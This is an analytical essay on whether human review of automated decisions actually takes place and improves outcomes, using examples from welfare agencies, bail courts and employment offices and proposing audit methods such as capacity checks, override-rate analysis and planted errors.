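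Judging review by whether it improves decisions has other odd consequences. If the system made no mistakes, even the most careful reviewer could not improve its decisions, so her oversight would not be meaningful. A manager also could not know whether oversight had taken place that day, because that would depend on facts that might emerge months later. A manager can tell staff to read the claimant's letters before deciding, but telling them to improve the decision gives them little guidance on what to do.

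The ICO's draft guidance in Britain avoids this by describing what a reviewer must know and be able to do. Under that guidance, the caseworker's involvement could be meaningful and still do harm, so it is possible to say that she followed the rule but the rule failed.

The same EDPS paper takes four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues. The system must let the person intervene, and the person must have the information to evaluate its decisions, be free to override them, and have intentions that suit the role. An investigator can check most of these conditions without knowing whether the decisions improved. If "meaningful" referred to these conditions and "effective" to the results, the first term would correspond to policy-practice decoupling and the second to means-ends decoupling.

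One of the paper's examples shows why this is useful. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had formal authority to change a person's group, but according to the EDPS, they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. We can conclude that those offices weren't carrying out review even if we don't know whether any job seeker would have done better in another group.

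The EDPS wrote a practical guide for people who design oversight, and they should aim for better decisions. Its definitions cause problems only if an auditor uses them to decide whether an agency has obeyed a rule.

### Purposes that nobody states

Review that doesn't achieve its stated purpose may still do something that somebody wants. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many reviewers are stand-ins, but they don't count them. They also describe "faux goals", which are stated in place of the real ones. For example, a profession that fears losing its jobs has a reason to argue that only its members can catch the computer's errors. The argument may be correct, but if jobs are the real concern, a more accurate computer won't satisfy the profession.

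Goldenfein, in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, takes a similar view of organisations that use automated decision-making (ADM). He finds it hard to understand why policymakers remain so attached to human oversight when studies consistently indicate that it doesn't improve performance. ("Consistently" is a little strong, since Green found at least one exception.) His explanation is that the rules give managers a tool for balancing legal compliance, efficiency and the distribution of liability.

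If he is right about a given agency, its review shows means-ends decoupling when judged by the stated purpose but works quite well when judged by the managers' purpose. The gap is then between the policy's stated purpose and what the people in charge want from it, which neither of the sociologists' two terms was designed to describe.

But an unstated benefit doesn't have to be anyone's plan. Dick (2015), in *From Rational Myth to Self-Fulfilling Prophecy?*, studied part-time work in the UK police. Its official purpose was to keep the skills of experienced officers, most of them women, who might otherwise leave. Dick found that it seemed to bring few benefits to the units that employed part-time officers, and that people thought it interfered with operational goals. She treats it as a lasting case of means-ends decoupling. This is puzzling because theorists had suggested such a policy would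 be hard to sustain once people stopped believing in it.

She explains it with the sociologist Robert Merton's distinction between a policy's manifest functions, which people intend and recognise, and its latent functions, which they don't. The policy made managers accountable for accommodating officers who wanted part-time work, so they were unwilling to refuse. Managers could also cite its official purpose to justify controversial ways of placing part-time officers in frontline roles. Sometimes this accidentally brought the policy back into line with its purpose, because officers were then placed where the force could use their skills.

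Something similar could happen with human review. If a caseworker must check every stoppage, the claimant has someone to telephone, and that person has a reason to answer. The caseworker might cite the review's official purpose to justify spending an hour on a difficult file when her manager wants her to move on, and so catch a mistake. This is only an analogy, but it suggests that scrapping a review that fails its stated purpose may also remove benefits nobody has listed.

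Ramoglou and colleagues use the term "institutional game" for cases where policymakers know from the start that a policy won't do what it promises. The policymakers promote a practice for appearances and silently expect organisations to adopt it only on paper. The main example is a development charity with projects in South-East Asia. Its UK head office began to count "beneficiaries", and staff in the Asia office took the count seriously. They replaced small experimental projects with ones that produced large numbers, and avoided campaigning work because its effects were hard to count. The number of toilets rose, but there was hardly any evidence that local people's health improved.

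The UK director who had introduced the count told the researchers that its only purpose was to give supporters a sense of the charity's scale. He was frustrated that some people had come to think the count was the most important thing. In this account, the Asia office went wrong by carrying out a policy that head office wanted it to adopt for show, and policy-practice decoupling would have been better.

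There are two reasons for caution. The director explained his intentions after the count had caused trouble, and a director who had once believed in it might have said the same thing. Ramoglou and colleagues also limit their argument to auditing and accounting practices that quantify an organisation's work. They exclude practices that express ethical commitments, such as respect for human rights, and human review partly expresses such a commitment. Their account fits a target for the number of completed reviews much better than it fits the review itself. Even if legislators and officials privately understood that a check was for show, the claimants who relied on it did not know this.

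### The person who takes the blame

Green argues that human oversight helps agencies and vendors escape blame, and Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how the blame falls on a person who had limited control over the automated system that failed. Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the system.

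Her first example is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. After an automatic shutdown, a pressure-release valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water was in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer the amount from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

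Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made it much worse, but they had acted on wrong information from a badly designed control room. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe that workers were unclogging when the trouble started. A presidential commission recommended more attention to the design of such controls, but also said that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

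Elish writes that a person can end up in this position "accidentally or intentionally". The operators at Three Mile Island were there to run the plant, and nothing in her account suggests that its owners employed them to take the blame. Similarly, a caseworker whose name appears at the bottom of every letter may receive complaints that should go to the people who bought the system, even if the agency added her name only so that claimants would know whom to call.

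### Telling a hidden purpose from a side effect

Managers can benefit from a review without having wanted the benefit. An investigator can call the benefit a purpose only with evidence that someone adopted or kept the review because of it. Intent affects the remedy, but not whether the review fails its stated purpose. If blame falls on the caseworker by accident, her managers may be glad to learn of it and change the process, but if they wanted someone to blame, telling them would give them no new information.

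Documents from before the review began are the most direct evidence, but they often don't establish the motive. Two Boeing 737 Max crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and Boeing at first blamed the pilots. Crootof and colleagues report that the company had earlier considered and rejected a warning light that would have alerted pilots when its automated flight-control system failed to activate. Boeing had also misled the regulator about the system, so the pilots' training materials were inadequate. These facts show that people at Boeing left pilots poorly informed, but not that anyone did so in order to have pilots to blame. A wish to save money or time could explain the same choices.

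We learn more from how an organisation responds to bad news. In 2017 the US destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with another ship and ten sailors died. The crew had lost track of which station was steering, partly because the notice showing this was in tiny type. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same navigation system. At that point one could reasonably have suspected that the Navy was blaming the captain to protect the system. But after surveying its crews, the Navy decided to replace the touchscreens with physical throttles and wheels, which is hard to reconcile with a settled wish to leave the design alone. An investigator should therefore wait to see whether people keep refusing a cheap repair before inferring such a wish.

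The Polish employment offices provide stronger evidence, because some managers stopped advisers from correcting the algorithm even though the policy allowed it. Those managers clearly didn't want corrections, but it is less clear what they did want. Their fear of scrutiny from above suggests that they wanted to avoid trouble, which isn't the same as wanting someone to blame.

Another approach is to see whether the review continues when its hidden benefit disappears. If an employer has managers click through automated rejections only to stay outside the rules on automated decisions, it should drop the practice once those rules relax. Britain's reform of February 2026 comes close to testing this, because more employers can now leave the decision to a computer, provided they offer the required safeguards. But an employer might also drop its reviewers to save wages, or keep them because the safeguards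 cost more than the review. Comparing British employers with similar ones in the EU, where the older rules still apply, would remove some of the doubt.

To judge whether a policymaker's demand is real, Ramoglou and colleagues suggest looking at sanctions. The demand is real if the policymaker ties punishment to results or actually punishes an organisation that only pretends to comply. This test is useful, but their own analysis shows its limits. A policymaker who issues an instruction may believe in the practice, be indifferent to how organisations respond, doubt the practice but expect them to carry it out anyway, or doubt it and expect them only to pretend. Both the believer and the doubter who insists on compliance may punish organisations that ignore the instruction, so punishment shows that a policymaker wants review to happen but not that she thinks it works. A lack of punishment may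 only mean that the regulator has too few inspectors.

Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state which role the reviewer has, or at least to require the organisations that design or use the system to state it, which would make some of this detective work unnecessary. An organisation that defended its statement well could be supervised less closely, while one that refused to give a statement or gave an inaccurate one could face fines or a presumption of bad faith. They doubt that any designer would admit to wanting a reviewer who takes the blame, so some of the statements would be false. But others could still hold an organisation to a false statement it had made in advance. If the benefits agency had declared that its hearings were there to catch wrongful stoppages, it could not answer the count of 36 mistakes by saying that the hearings had only ever been about dignity.

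## How to find out whether review takes place

An investigator looking for policy-practice decoupling compares what a rule requires with what staff do, and she can start before anyone has settled what the review is for. She can read the rule, calculate whether staff could have followed it, examine their records, and then plant some wrong cases to see whether reviewers catch them. This order saves effort because the first two steps take little work and sometimes settle the matter before she needs the agency's logs or cooperation.

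### Reading the rule and the software

The investigator needs a list of the acts the rule requires. In the benefits agency, a member of staff might have to open the file, consider what the claimant sent in, and decide before the payment stops, with the power to reject the proposal. If the law and the staff manual differ, she needs a list for each. She also has to look at the software, since staff can do only what it allows.

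In April 2022 a new Australian law required officials to consider a job seeker's circumstances and use their discretion before reducing or cancelling income support. According to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*, nobody coded this step into the computer system, which went on cancelling payments automatically whenever someone recorded that a job seeker had missed a requirement. The officials didn't exercise their discretion outside the system either. Information Age reports that 1,009 job seekers were affected. In *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, the Commonwealth Ombudsman asked why the responsible department took so long to discover that its policies, processes and systems didn't reflect the law.

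An official had to record each missed requirement, so a person took part, and the officials followed the steps on their screens. The process was still policy-practice decoupling when judged against the law, because nobody made the decision the law required.

Sometimes the rule doesn't require review of individual decisions. The US Department of Veterans Affairs inspector general's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined claims that a computer had processed from beginning to end. Staff checked quality afterwards, and the report recommended revising their checklists so that automated decisions get the same scrutiny as others. Staff could have completed every checklist faithfully and still missed faults the checklists didn't cover.

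An investigator can learn from the rule what to look for, but not what anyone did. If the rule requires only that staff "check" each proposal, she has to decide what "check" means and state her choice, because the diagnosis may depend on it.

### Counting the hours

Suppose the benefits agency has five reviewers, who each spend 150 hours a month on review, and its system proposes 10,000 stoppages a month. Together the reviewers have 750 hours, or 4.5 minutes per case. If reading a file properly takes 20 minutes, they can review at most 2,250 cases a month, fewer than one in four. The agency would need about 22 reviewers to review them all.

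If the 20-minute figure is right, at least 7,750 claimants didn't get the review the rule entitled them to, regardless of what is in the manual or how hard the staff worked. The investigator can conclude this from a staff list and a case count, without guessing what anyone was thinking. The diagnosis is policy-practice decoupling caused by a lack of capacity.

The agency will dispute the 20 minutes. If a file takes four, the same five people could review 11,250 cases and have time to spare. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an experiment on checking lawsuits the defendant hasn't answered, reports that court staff typically spend about four minutes on a case. The researchers allowed their participants up to ten because they were less experienced. A short review may be a real one if the reviewer knows exactly which three documents matter.

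The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document, accepts that no single review time is ideal. It suggests going through the process several times with the reviewers to estimate how long a decision takes, using made-up data if necessary. The investigator can do the same and report the break-even point along with her estimate. Here the agency could have reviewed everything only if a file took 4.5 minutes or less, and readers can judge whether that is believable.

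A system's accuracy is a poor guide to how much review an agency needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's.

A reviewer needs more than time. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, the source of the EDPS's four conditions, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out that a job can be so dull that anyone's mind would wander. They also warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. The investigator can test for pseudo-options by sitting at a reviewer's desk and trying to reject a proposal. The Dutch authority gives the example of a manager who sees at once that an alert concerns the wrong employee but has never received instructions for changing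 anything in the system.

A capacity check can show that review didn't take place, but it can't show that it did, because staff who have time to review decisions may not use it for that. In Robodebt, an Australian scheme that matched tax records with benefit claims and sent people debt notices, many employees processed the notices without proper review. The EDPS says that these staff had the theoretical power and understanding to override the system, but their targets rewarded the number of notices issued.

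### What a record can prove

If the staff could have done the work, the next step is to check whether the records show that they did. The most useful records are those that the computer makes as a by-product, such as who opened which document, when, and for how long. Reasons written by reviewers are also useful. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its guidance on auditing AI, asks organisations to log when a reviewer overrides the system and why. It also asks for the considerations behind reviewers' final decisions. These matter because nominal review consists mostly of confirmations, so a log of overrides alone would reveal little about it.

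Average review times can mislead. The five reviewers in the example spend an average of 4.5 minutes per case whether they skim every file or read 2,250 files for 20 minutes each and never open the other 7,750. Only the times for individual cases show the difference. These times should also be broken down by what the system proposed, because an average for all candidates would have hidden the neglect of low scorers that the ICO found in recruitment.

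Even detailed times can't prove that a reviewer read a file, since it may be open on her screen while she answers the telephone, although a time of two seconds proves that she didn't. The software may also fill in answers for her. In the default-judgment experiment, participants had to mark each legal requirement as satisfied or not, and when the ten minutes ran out, the website marked any unfinished ones as satisfied. That was reasonable for an experiment, but in a court's own records the same setting would make an unfinished check look like a person's finding.

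Staff can also write records to look right. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) cites a survey of 100 practitioners about keeping records for accountability. Most of those who noticed a change in their organisation thought it was an improvement, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing and content of records, categorised events favourably, or falsified them.

Brandes tested how much automatic checking of records can detect. He wrote three invented decision records and made 164 altered copies, each with one defect. The simplest check, for whether a record has all its required parts, rejected the 51 copies that lacked one and accepted the other 113. It also accepted a record whose rule, scope and limits were blank. He designed the defects himself, so the proportions don't apply to real archives. A more important result doesn't depend on those proportions. Even his strictest checks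 accept a false record that is complete and consistent, because no procedure that uses only the record can distinguish it from a true one.

An investigator needs evidence from sources that the reviewers and their managers don't control. If the notes say that a reviewer telephoned the claimant, she can ask the claimant or check the telephone bill. If they say that a reviewer considered a letter, the document store may show whether anyone opened it. She should also compare the reasons given across cases. Identical sentences in a hundred cases suggest that someone pasted them, but don't prove that nobody read the files, since a busy reviewer may read a file carefully and still paste the reasons.

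Complaints are a source that claimants control, but receiving few of them is weak evidence of good review. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that people may not know how to object, or may fear that objecting will count against them.

Recording corrections can also affect whether staff make them. Poland's employment offices told staff that the system recorded every change they made to a job seeker's profile. The Dutch authority cites research in which an adviser recalled a trainer warning staff not to correct profiles, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. If such a log shows few corrections, the system may have been accurate, nobody may have looked, or staff may have seen mistakes and been afraid to correct them.

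### Why the override rate cannot decide

Investigators usually look first at the override rate, the share of a system's outputs that reviewers change. It is easy to calculate and compare. EDPS reports that an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes a study in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70 percent of the time. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) compares six systems in American welfare offices and judges whether human oversight is nominal by how often reviewers are recorded as rejecting the system's recommendations.

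The override rate alone doesn't show whether review takes place. In an invented example, three agencies each receive 10,000 proposals to stop a payment, and reviewers at each agency overturn 200, so all three have an override rate of 2 percent.

In agency A, 800 of the proposals, or 8 percent, are wrong. Staff don't read the files, but they know that auditors distrust an overturn rate of zero, so they overturn 200 proposals at random. About 16 of these are wrong and about 184 are sound.

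In agency B, 800 proposals are also wrong. Staff read and consider every file, but the files contain too little information. The staff catch 120 errors and overturn 80 sound proposals.

In agency C, only 200 proposals are wrong, and the staff catch all of them.

| | Agency A | Agency B | Agency C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 800 | 800 | 200 |
| Overturned | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Errors caught | 16 | 120 | 200 |
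| Sound proposals overturned | 184 | 80 | 0 |
| Wrong results left | 968 | 760 | 0 |
| Diagnosis | Policy-practice decoupling | Means-ends decoupling | Neither |

The wrong results that remain after review are the errors staff missed plus the correct proposals they overturned. In agency A, staff missed 784 errors and overturned 184 correct proposals. That makes 968 wrong results, more than the 800 there would have been without review.

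Agency A shows policy-practice decoupling under any rule that requires staff to consider the case, because nobody considered one. Agency C has no gap of either kind. Agency B shows means-ends decoupling if its rule tells staff to read the file and decide, and if the purpose is to correct errors, since staff followed the rule and 680 of the 800 errors got through. But if the rule requires reviewers to have all the relevant information, agency B didn't follow it, and this is policy-practice decoupling. Agency B's review did a little good, since it left 760 wrong results instead of 800. I would be reluctant to say that this served the purpose, but it is a matter of degree.

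A more careful version of the measure compares the override rate with the system's error rate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists this among its signs of real review, and adds that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". The comparison reveals a problem in agencies A and B, where staff overturn 2 percent of proposals and 8 percent are wrong, but it can't distinguish one agency from the other. The rates can also match when review is poor. If agency C's staff had overturned 200 proposals at random, both rates would still have been 2 percent, but the staff would have caught only about four errors.

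The remark about operators who never override is also too strong. If 2 percent of proposals are wrong, a reviewer who handles 20 files has about a two-in-three chance of seeing no errors. An override rate of zero over thousands of files does show that she has no influence, but she may have read every file and found the system persuasive.

Override rates also change for reasons unrelated to errors. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) found that when people leave a programme and places open up, caseworkers shift their overrides towards that programme. The override rate could therefore rise without the system becoming less accurate.

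A high rate of agreement does not show that reviewers defer, because, like the Durham officers, they may have reached the same view themselves. In one laboratory study described in *Man and machine*, participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. An agency can separate agreement from deference by having reviewers record a judgement before they see the proposal, at least for a sample of cases, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends. How often reviewers then abandon their own judgement is much more informative than the override rate.

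The Dutch authority treats the override rate as a starting point for investigation, which seems about right. A sudden fall in the rate, or one reviewer who overturns nothing while her colleagues overturn 5 percent of decisions, is a good reason to examine some case files.

### Planting errors

A seeded error is a case known to be wrong that an investigator places among a reviewer's ordinary cases to see whether she catches it. EDPS describes a similar practice in airports, where software inserts realistic but fictional threats into the X-ray images that security staff are watching, at unpredictable moments, and immediately tells them whether they spotted each one. The Dutch authority and the ICO both suggest a version of this, which they call mystery shopping, for automated decisions.

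If the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones, staff would catch about 2 percent of them in agency A, 15 percent in agency B and 100 percent in agency C, which would distinguish three agencies that had looked identical. The investigator needs to plant enough errors, though. With only 20, agency A's staff would catch at least one about a third of the time, and agency B's would catch one or none about a sixth of the time, so the two could look alike by chance. A hundred would separate them fairly reliably and add only 1 percent to a month's work.

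She should also plant some proposals she has verified as sound, because otherwise a reviewer could score perfectly by rejecting everything. Agency A's staff overturn 2 percent of wrong proposals and 2 percent of sound ones, so their decisions don't depend on whether a proposal is sound. Agency B's staff overturn 15 percent of wrong proposals and fewer than 1 percent of sound ones, so they are responding to something in the files.

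Equal rates don't prove that nobody reviewed the cases. The caseworker who held 200 hearings listened to every claimant for half an hour, but she overturned one in ten of both kinds, so her decisions would look random on this test. Planting errors of different difficulty helps. In some files, a payslip could plainly show another person's name and date of birth, while in others only a telephone call would reveal the mistake. Reviewers who miss the payslips probably aren't reading the files, and checking the log may confirm this. However, automation bias can also lead a person to read the contradictory payslip and still accept the proposal. Reviewers who catch the payslips but miss the other errors are reading files that contain too little information, as in agency B.

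Asking reviewers how carefully they work is not enough to establish whether review takes place. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising a programming agent, distinguishes perceived oversight (how thorough and confident they feel), behavioural oversight (what they do to look for evidence beyond the agent's first output) and effective oversight (whether they find and deal with a seeded defect). The researchers tracked participants' eyes during six tasks, some of which contained a blatant defect, some a silent one and some none. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* summarises a controlled study of this kind, in which 36 participants were confident while missing silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal the fault. A log would have recorded those checks as real activity even though the participants missed the defects.

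The method works only where people can agree on what an error is. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), a study of AI in clinical decisions, had ten annotators rate the same 50 decisions. Their agreement on whether a decision contained an error was 0.28, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Their agreement on whether a decision was unacceptable was 0.04. A reviewer who "missed" one of those errors might have agreed with half the experts. In a benefits office, the investigator can avoid this problem by planting errors of fact, such as another person's income, and leaving out questions of judgement, such as whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment, but the result then applies only to errors of fact.

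Planted cases must not harm anyone, so they should concern fictional claimants, or the agency should stop the result from reaching a real one. They should also closely resemble ordinary files, because staff who learn to recognise them will read those and click through the rest, which would raise their scores without helping real claimants. The Dutch authority also warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question the algorithm openly. An agency can reduce that risk by telling staff in advance that some cases are planted and by using the results to fix the files and the workload before considering discipline. Staff who expect punishment for a missed error might start rejecting sound proposals to be safe, which is another reason to count those rejections too.

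## How to find out whether review improves outcomes

An agency can prove that its reviewers read the files and catch planted errors, and still not know whether review improves its decisions. A claim of means-ends decoupling is a claim about whether it does. To test that claim, an investigator compares the results after review with the results there would have been if the system's output had stood, and judges both against a stated purpose, which in this section is making correct decisions. Review that does not serve this purpose may still serve another, such as giving claimants a hearing.

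### Deciding the overturned cases again

In a benefits agency, the comparison only needs to cover cases where the reviewer overturned the system's proposal, because confirming a proposal leaves the result unchanged. If the software logs each proposal before review, the investigator can identify these cases and have experienced staff decide them again, with plenty of time and a telephone for inquiries.

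In the earlier example of three agencies with the same override rate, reviewers at agency B overturned 200 of 10,000 proposals. The second look would show that 120 of these changes were right and 80 were wrong, a net gain of 40 correct decisions.

A gain of 40 is unlikely to be due to chance. If each change were as likely to be wrong as right, the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of about 14 (the square root of 200), and a difference of 40 or more in either direction would occur about once in 200 tries. The 95 percent range for the net gain is about 12 to 68.

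This count gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, which few people would accept. A claimant whose payment is wrongly stopped can lose her home, while the agency loses some money when a payment is wrongly continued. If a wrongful stoppage is w times as bad as a wrongful continuation, the net benefit of agency B's review is 120w − 80, which is positive if w is more than two thirds. The caseworker who held 200 hearings made two good changes and 18 bad ones, so her review improved matters only if w is more than nine, as some people would say it is.

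The staff who decide the cases again will also make mistakes. If they are wrong one time in ten, whichever decision is correct, the measured gain in agency B falls from 40 to 32. They also shouldn't know what the first reviewer did. Mixing in some accepted cases keeps them from knowing, and the agency needs to check accepted cases anyway.

An investigator who looks only at the 200 overturned cases can't tell how many errors the reviewers missed. For all those cases show, the system might have made only 120 mistakes, all of which the reviewers caught. In fact, 680 of the 9,800 accepted proposals were wrong, or 6.9 percent. A random sample of 500 accepted cases would contain about 35 wrong ones, and from that the investigator could estimate that the reviewers had missed between roughly 460 and 900 errors. Even the low end of that range is nearly four times the number they caught.

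The log has to keep the system's original output. If a reviewer can correct a claimant's record and run the system again, the new result may overwrite the old one and make a real correction look like agreement. The method also evaluates review only with the system the agency already has. If the promise of review reassured the agency into buying a worse system, as Green fears it may, then review led to some of the errors it now corrects, and deciding cases again won't reveal this.

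### When the comparison needs a trial

Somebody with enough time can usually find out whether a payment was rightly stopped, but a judge deciding on bail has to predict what a defendant will do. If she detains him, nobody learns whether he would have come back to court. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. Having another judge decide the case doesn't help, since that judge doesn't know either.

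A different problem arises when the system only gives advice. The final decision then already reflects that advice, and the investigator can't remove its influence. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received a recommendation in some cases but not in others. In cases that could have gone either way, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 40 percent. To find out what the judges would have decided without the system, an investigator therefore has to withhold its recommendations in some cases, chosen at random so that the two groups are alike.

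Random assignment is also the way to measure effects beyond the decision itself, such as whether fewer claimants fall behind with their rent. The trouble is the number of cases it takes. Suppose the benefits agency sends a random half of its proposals to reviewers and lets the other half take effect, then finds out how many results in each group were wrong. The number of cases needed in each group is approximately

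n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of wrong results without review, and p₂ is the share with review. The value of z₁ is 1.96 if the agency accepts a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference that isn't there, and z₂ is 0.84 if it wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference (80 percent power).

In agency B, 8.0 percent of results would be wrong without review and 7.6 percent with it. The sum in square brackets is 0.0736 + 0.0702, or about 0.144. Dividing by the square of the difference, 0.004, gives roughly 9,000, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 70,000 cases in each group. At 10,000 proposals a month, the trial would take 14 months, and someone would have to establish the right answer in all 140,000 cases.

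Deciding the 200 overturned cases again has about the same power as the trial but needs only a single month's proposals. The trial needs many more because chance puts more of the system's mistakes into one group than the other, which can easily hide a difference of 0.4 percentage points. The log avoids this problem because it contains both results for the same case.

Larger effects take far fewer cases to detect. If review halved the wrong results, from 8 percent to 4, about 550 cases in each group would be enough. Assigning whole reviewers or offices instead of single cases raises the number needed, because cases handled by the same person tend to turn out alike. With 500 cases per reviewer and a correlation of only 0.01 between the results of one reviewer's cases, the agency would need about six times as many.

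So a small trial that finds no difference is weak evidence about whether review improves outcomes. With 1,000 cases in each group, the agency would have about a 6 percent chance of detecting the improvement in agency B. A typical result would be compatible both with review that does harm and with review that removes a third of the errors, and would therefore not be enough to establish means-ends decoupling.

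### What experiments on people and AI find on average

Researchers have run hundreds of experiments comparing people who work with an AI system to people who work without one. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers in a meta-analysis. AI agents can update the analysis by finding new papers and extracting their results. The figures here come from its October 2026 run.

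On average, people working with generative AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.35 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. In 2024 the same researchers had pooled 370 results, mostly from older kinds of AI, and found the same pattern, with a gain of 0.64 and a loss of 0.23. The two sets of studies hardly overlap, which makes the pattern more convincing.

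A review rule depends on people improving the AI's results, and neither figure measures exactly that. The gain of 0.53 measures how much AI helps people. The loss of 0.35 is closer, but it measures the effect of adding a person to the AI only where the AI was the better of the two. Since the better of the two is always at least as good as the AI alone, the figure probably understates the value of adding a person. Picking the higher of two measured averages also slightly overstates how well the better one did, because part of the difference between them is chance.

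For decisions, the AI alone was clearly better than people alone. When the task was to create something, the two performed more alike. Review rules are about decisions, so the more discouraging reading is probably the relevant one. More encouragingly, people and AI together compared better with the stronger of the two working alone when they divided the work. A reviewer would be dividing the work by telephoning claimants while the system compares records, but not by reading the same screen the system has just read.

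Vaccaro and colleagues could make the comparison with the better performer for only 171 of the results, from 54 experiments, because most studies never measured the AI alone. Excluding the eight outliers among those experiments reduces the loss to 0.20. The results also vary so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. The agents may have made mistakes that nobody noticed, since the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. A second AI model, from a different developer, agreed with 90 percent of the screening decisions and 83 percent of the final choices.

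### Bail judges who overrode a recommendation

The most direct evidence about officials comes from bail decisions. Judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city see a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain each defendant, and they can override the recommendation. By law, they must consider only the risk that the defendant will miss court or commit a new crime, so the purpose is unusually clear.

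*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants. Suppose a judge releases 70 of every 100 defendants, and 12 of those 70 miss court or are arrested again. The algorithm would instead release the 70 with the lowest risk scores. If only 10 of them would have missed court or been arrested again, the judge's overrides made outcomes worse. Keeping the number of releases the same separates a judge who predicts badly from one who is just more lenient.

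To calculate that figure of 10, the researchers had to estimate how defendants whom the judge had detained would have behaved if released. They could do this because cases were assigned to judges more or less by chance, so other judges had released similar defendants. They looked at how misconduct changed as judges released more of the people below a given score, and extended the trend to the point where a judge would release all of them. The results depend on that extrapolation, though they changed little when the researchers extrapolated in several other ways.

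At the same release rates, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent of the average rate. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Nearly 70 percent did no better than they would have by overriding recommendations at random, much like the caseworker who rejected one proposal in ten whether it was right or wrong.

The other 10 percent beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did for defendants who looked similar on paper, so they seem to have made better use of information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also much more likely to have worked in law enforcement, and they became stricter with low-risk defendants after hearing a case in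 which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

Judged by accuracy, this is the best example of means-ends decoupling in the research on overrides. The judges plainly used their discretion, and on average this defeated the law's purpose in granting it. The court might as well drop overrides if no judge could outperform the algorithm, but some can, so it could ask what they do differently or limit the discretion of the others. An agency could use the same approach on its own reviewers, as long as cases are assigned to them by chance and each has overturned enough decisions to assess.

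### A trial in which the judge did better than the formula

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to show the opposite. *Man and machine* describes it as the first field trial of its kind on judicial decisions. A scoring formula called the Public Safety Assessment recommended either cash bail, which the arrested person must deposit to go free, or release on a signature alone. The judge saw the recommendation in a random half of cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 of the trial's cases, about 40 percent.

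Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it about 6 percentage points more often but didn't make the decisions measurably more accurate. A trial of that size could easily miss an improvement as small as the one in agency B.

The comparison with the formula alone matters more for review. The trial never let the formula decide, but the researchers could still make the comparison because they could calculate what the formula would have recommended in every case. The judge saw the recommendation in 948 cases and agreed with it in 716, where the formula alone would have produced the same result. In 162 cases the judge released someone for whom the formula recommended cash bail, so the researchers could see how that person behaved. In the remaining 70 the judge imposed bail against the recommendation, so they could not see how the person would have behaved under the formula's decision.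 The researchers worked out the best and worst the formula could have done in cases like these and reported the range between them.

Across that whole range, the formula alone imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. It also made significantly more mistakes overall about who would commit a new violent crime. Llama 3, a 2024 language model that Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the same information, was also too harsh. So in this case, a person who could reject a recommendation did better than the recommendation alone.

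The two bail studies disagree less than they seem to, because they address different questions. In Dane County, the formula recommended cash bail in 35 percent of those 948 cases and the judge imposed it in 26 percent. Only about 5 percent of the people in the trial were recorded as committing a new violent crime. When so few do, anyone who imposes cash bail less often will impose it unnecessarily in fewer cases, even if she can't tell who is dangerous. So the judge may have done better by being more lenient rather than by predicting better. Angelova and colleagues remove this advantage by holding the release rate fixed.

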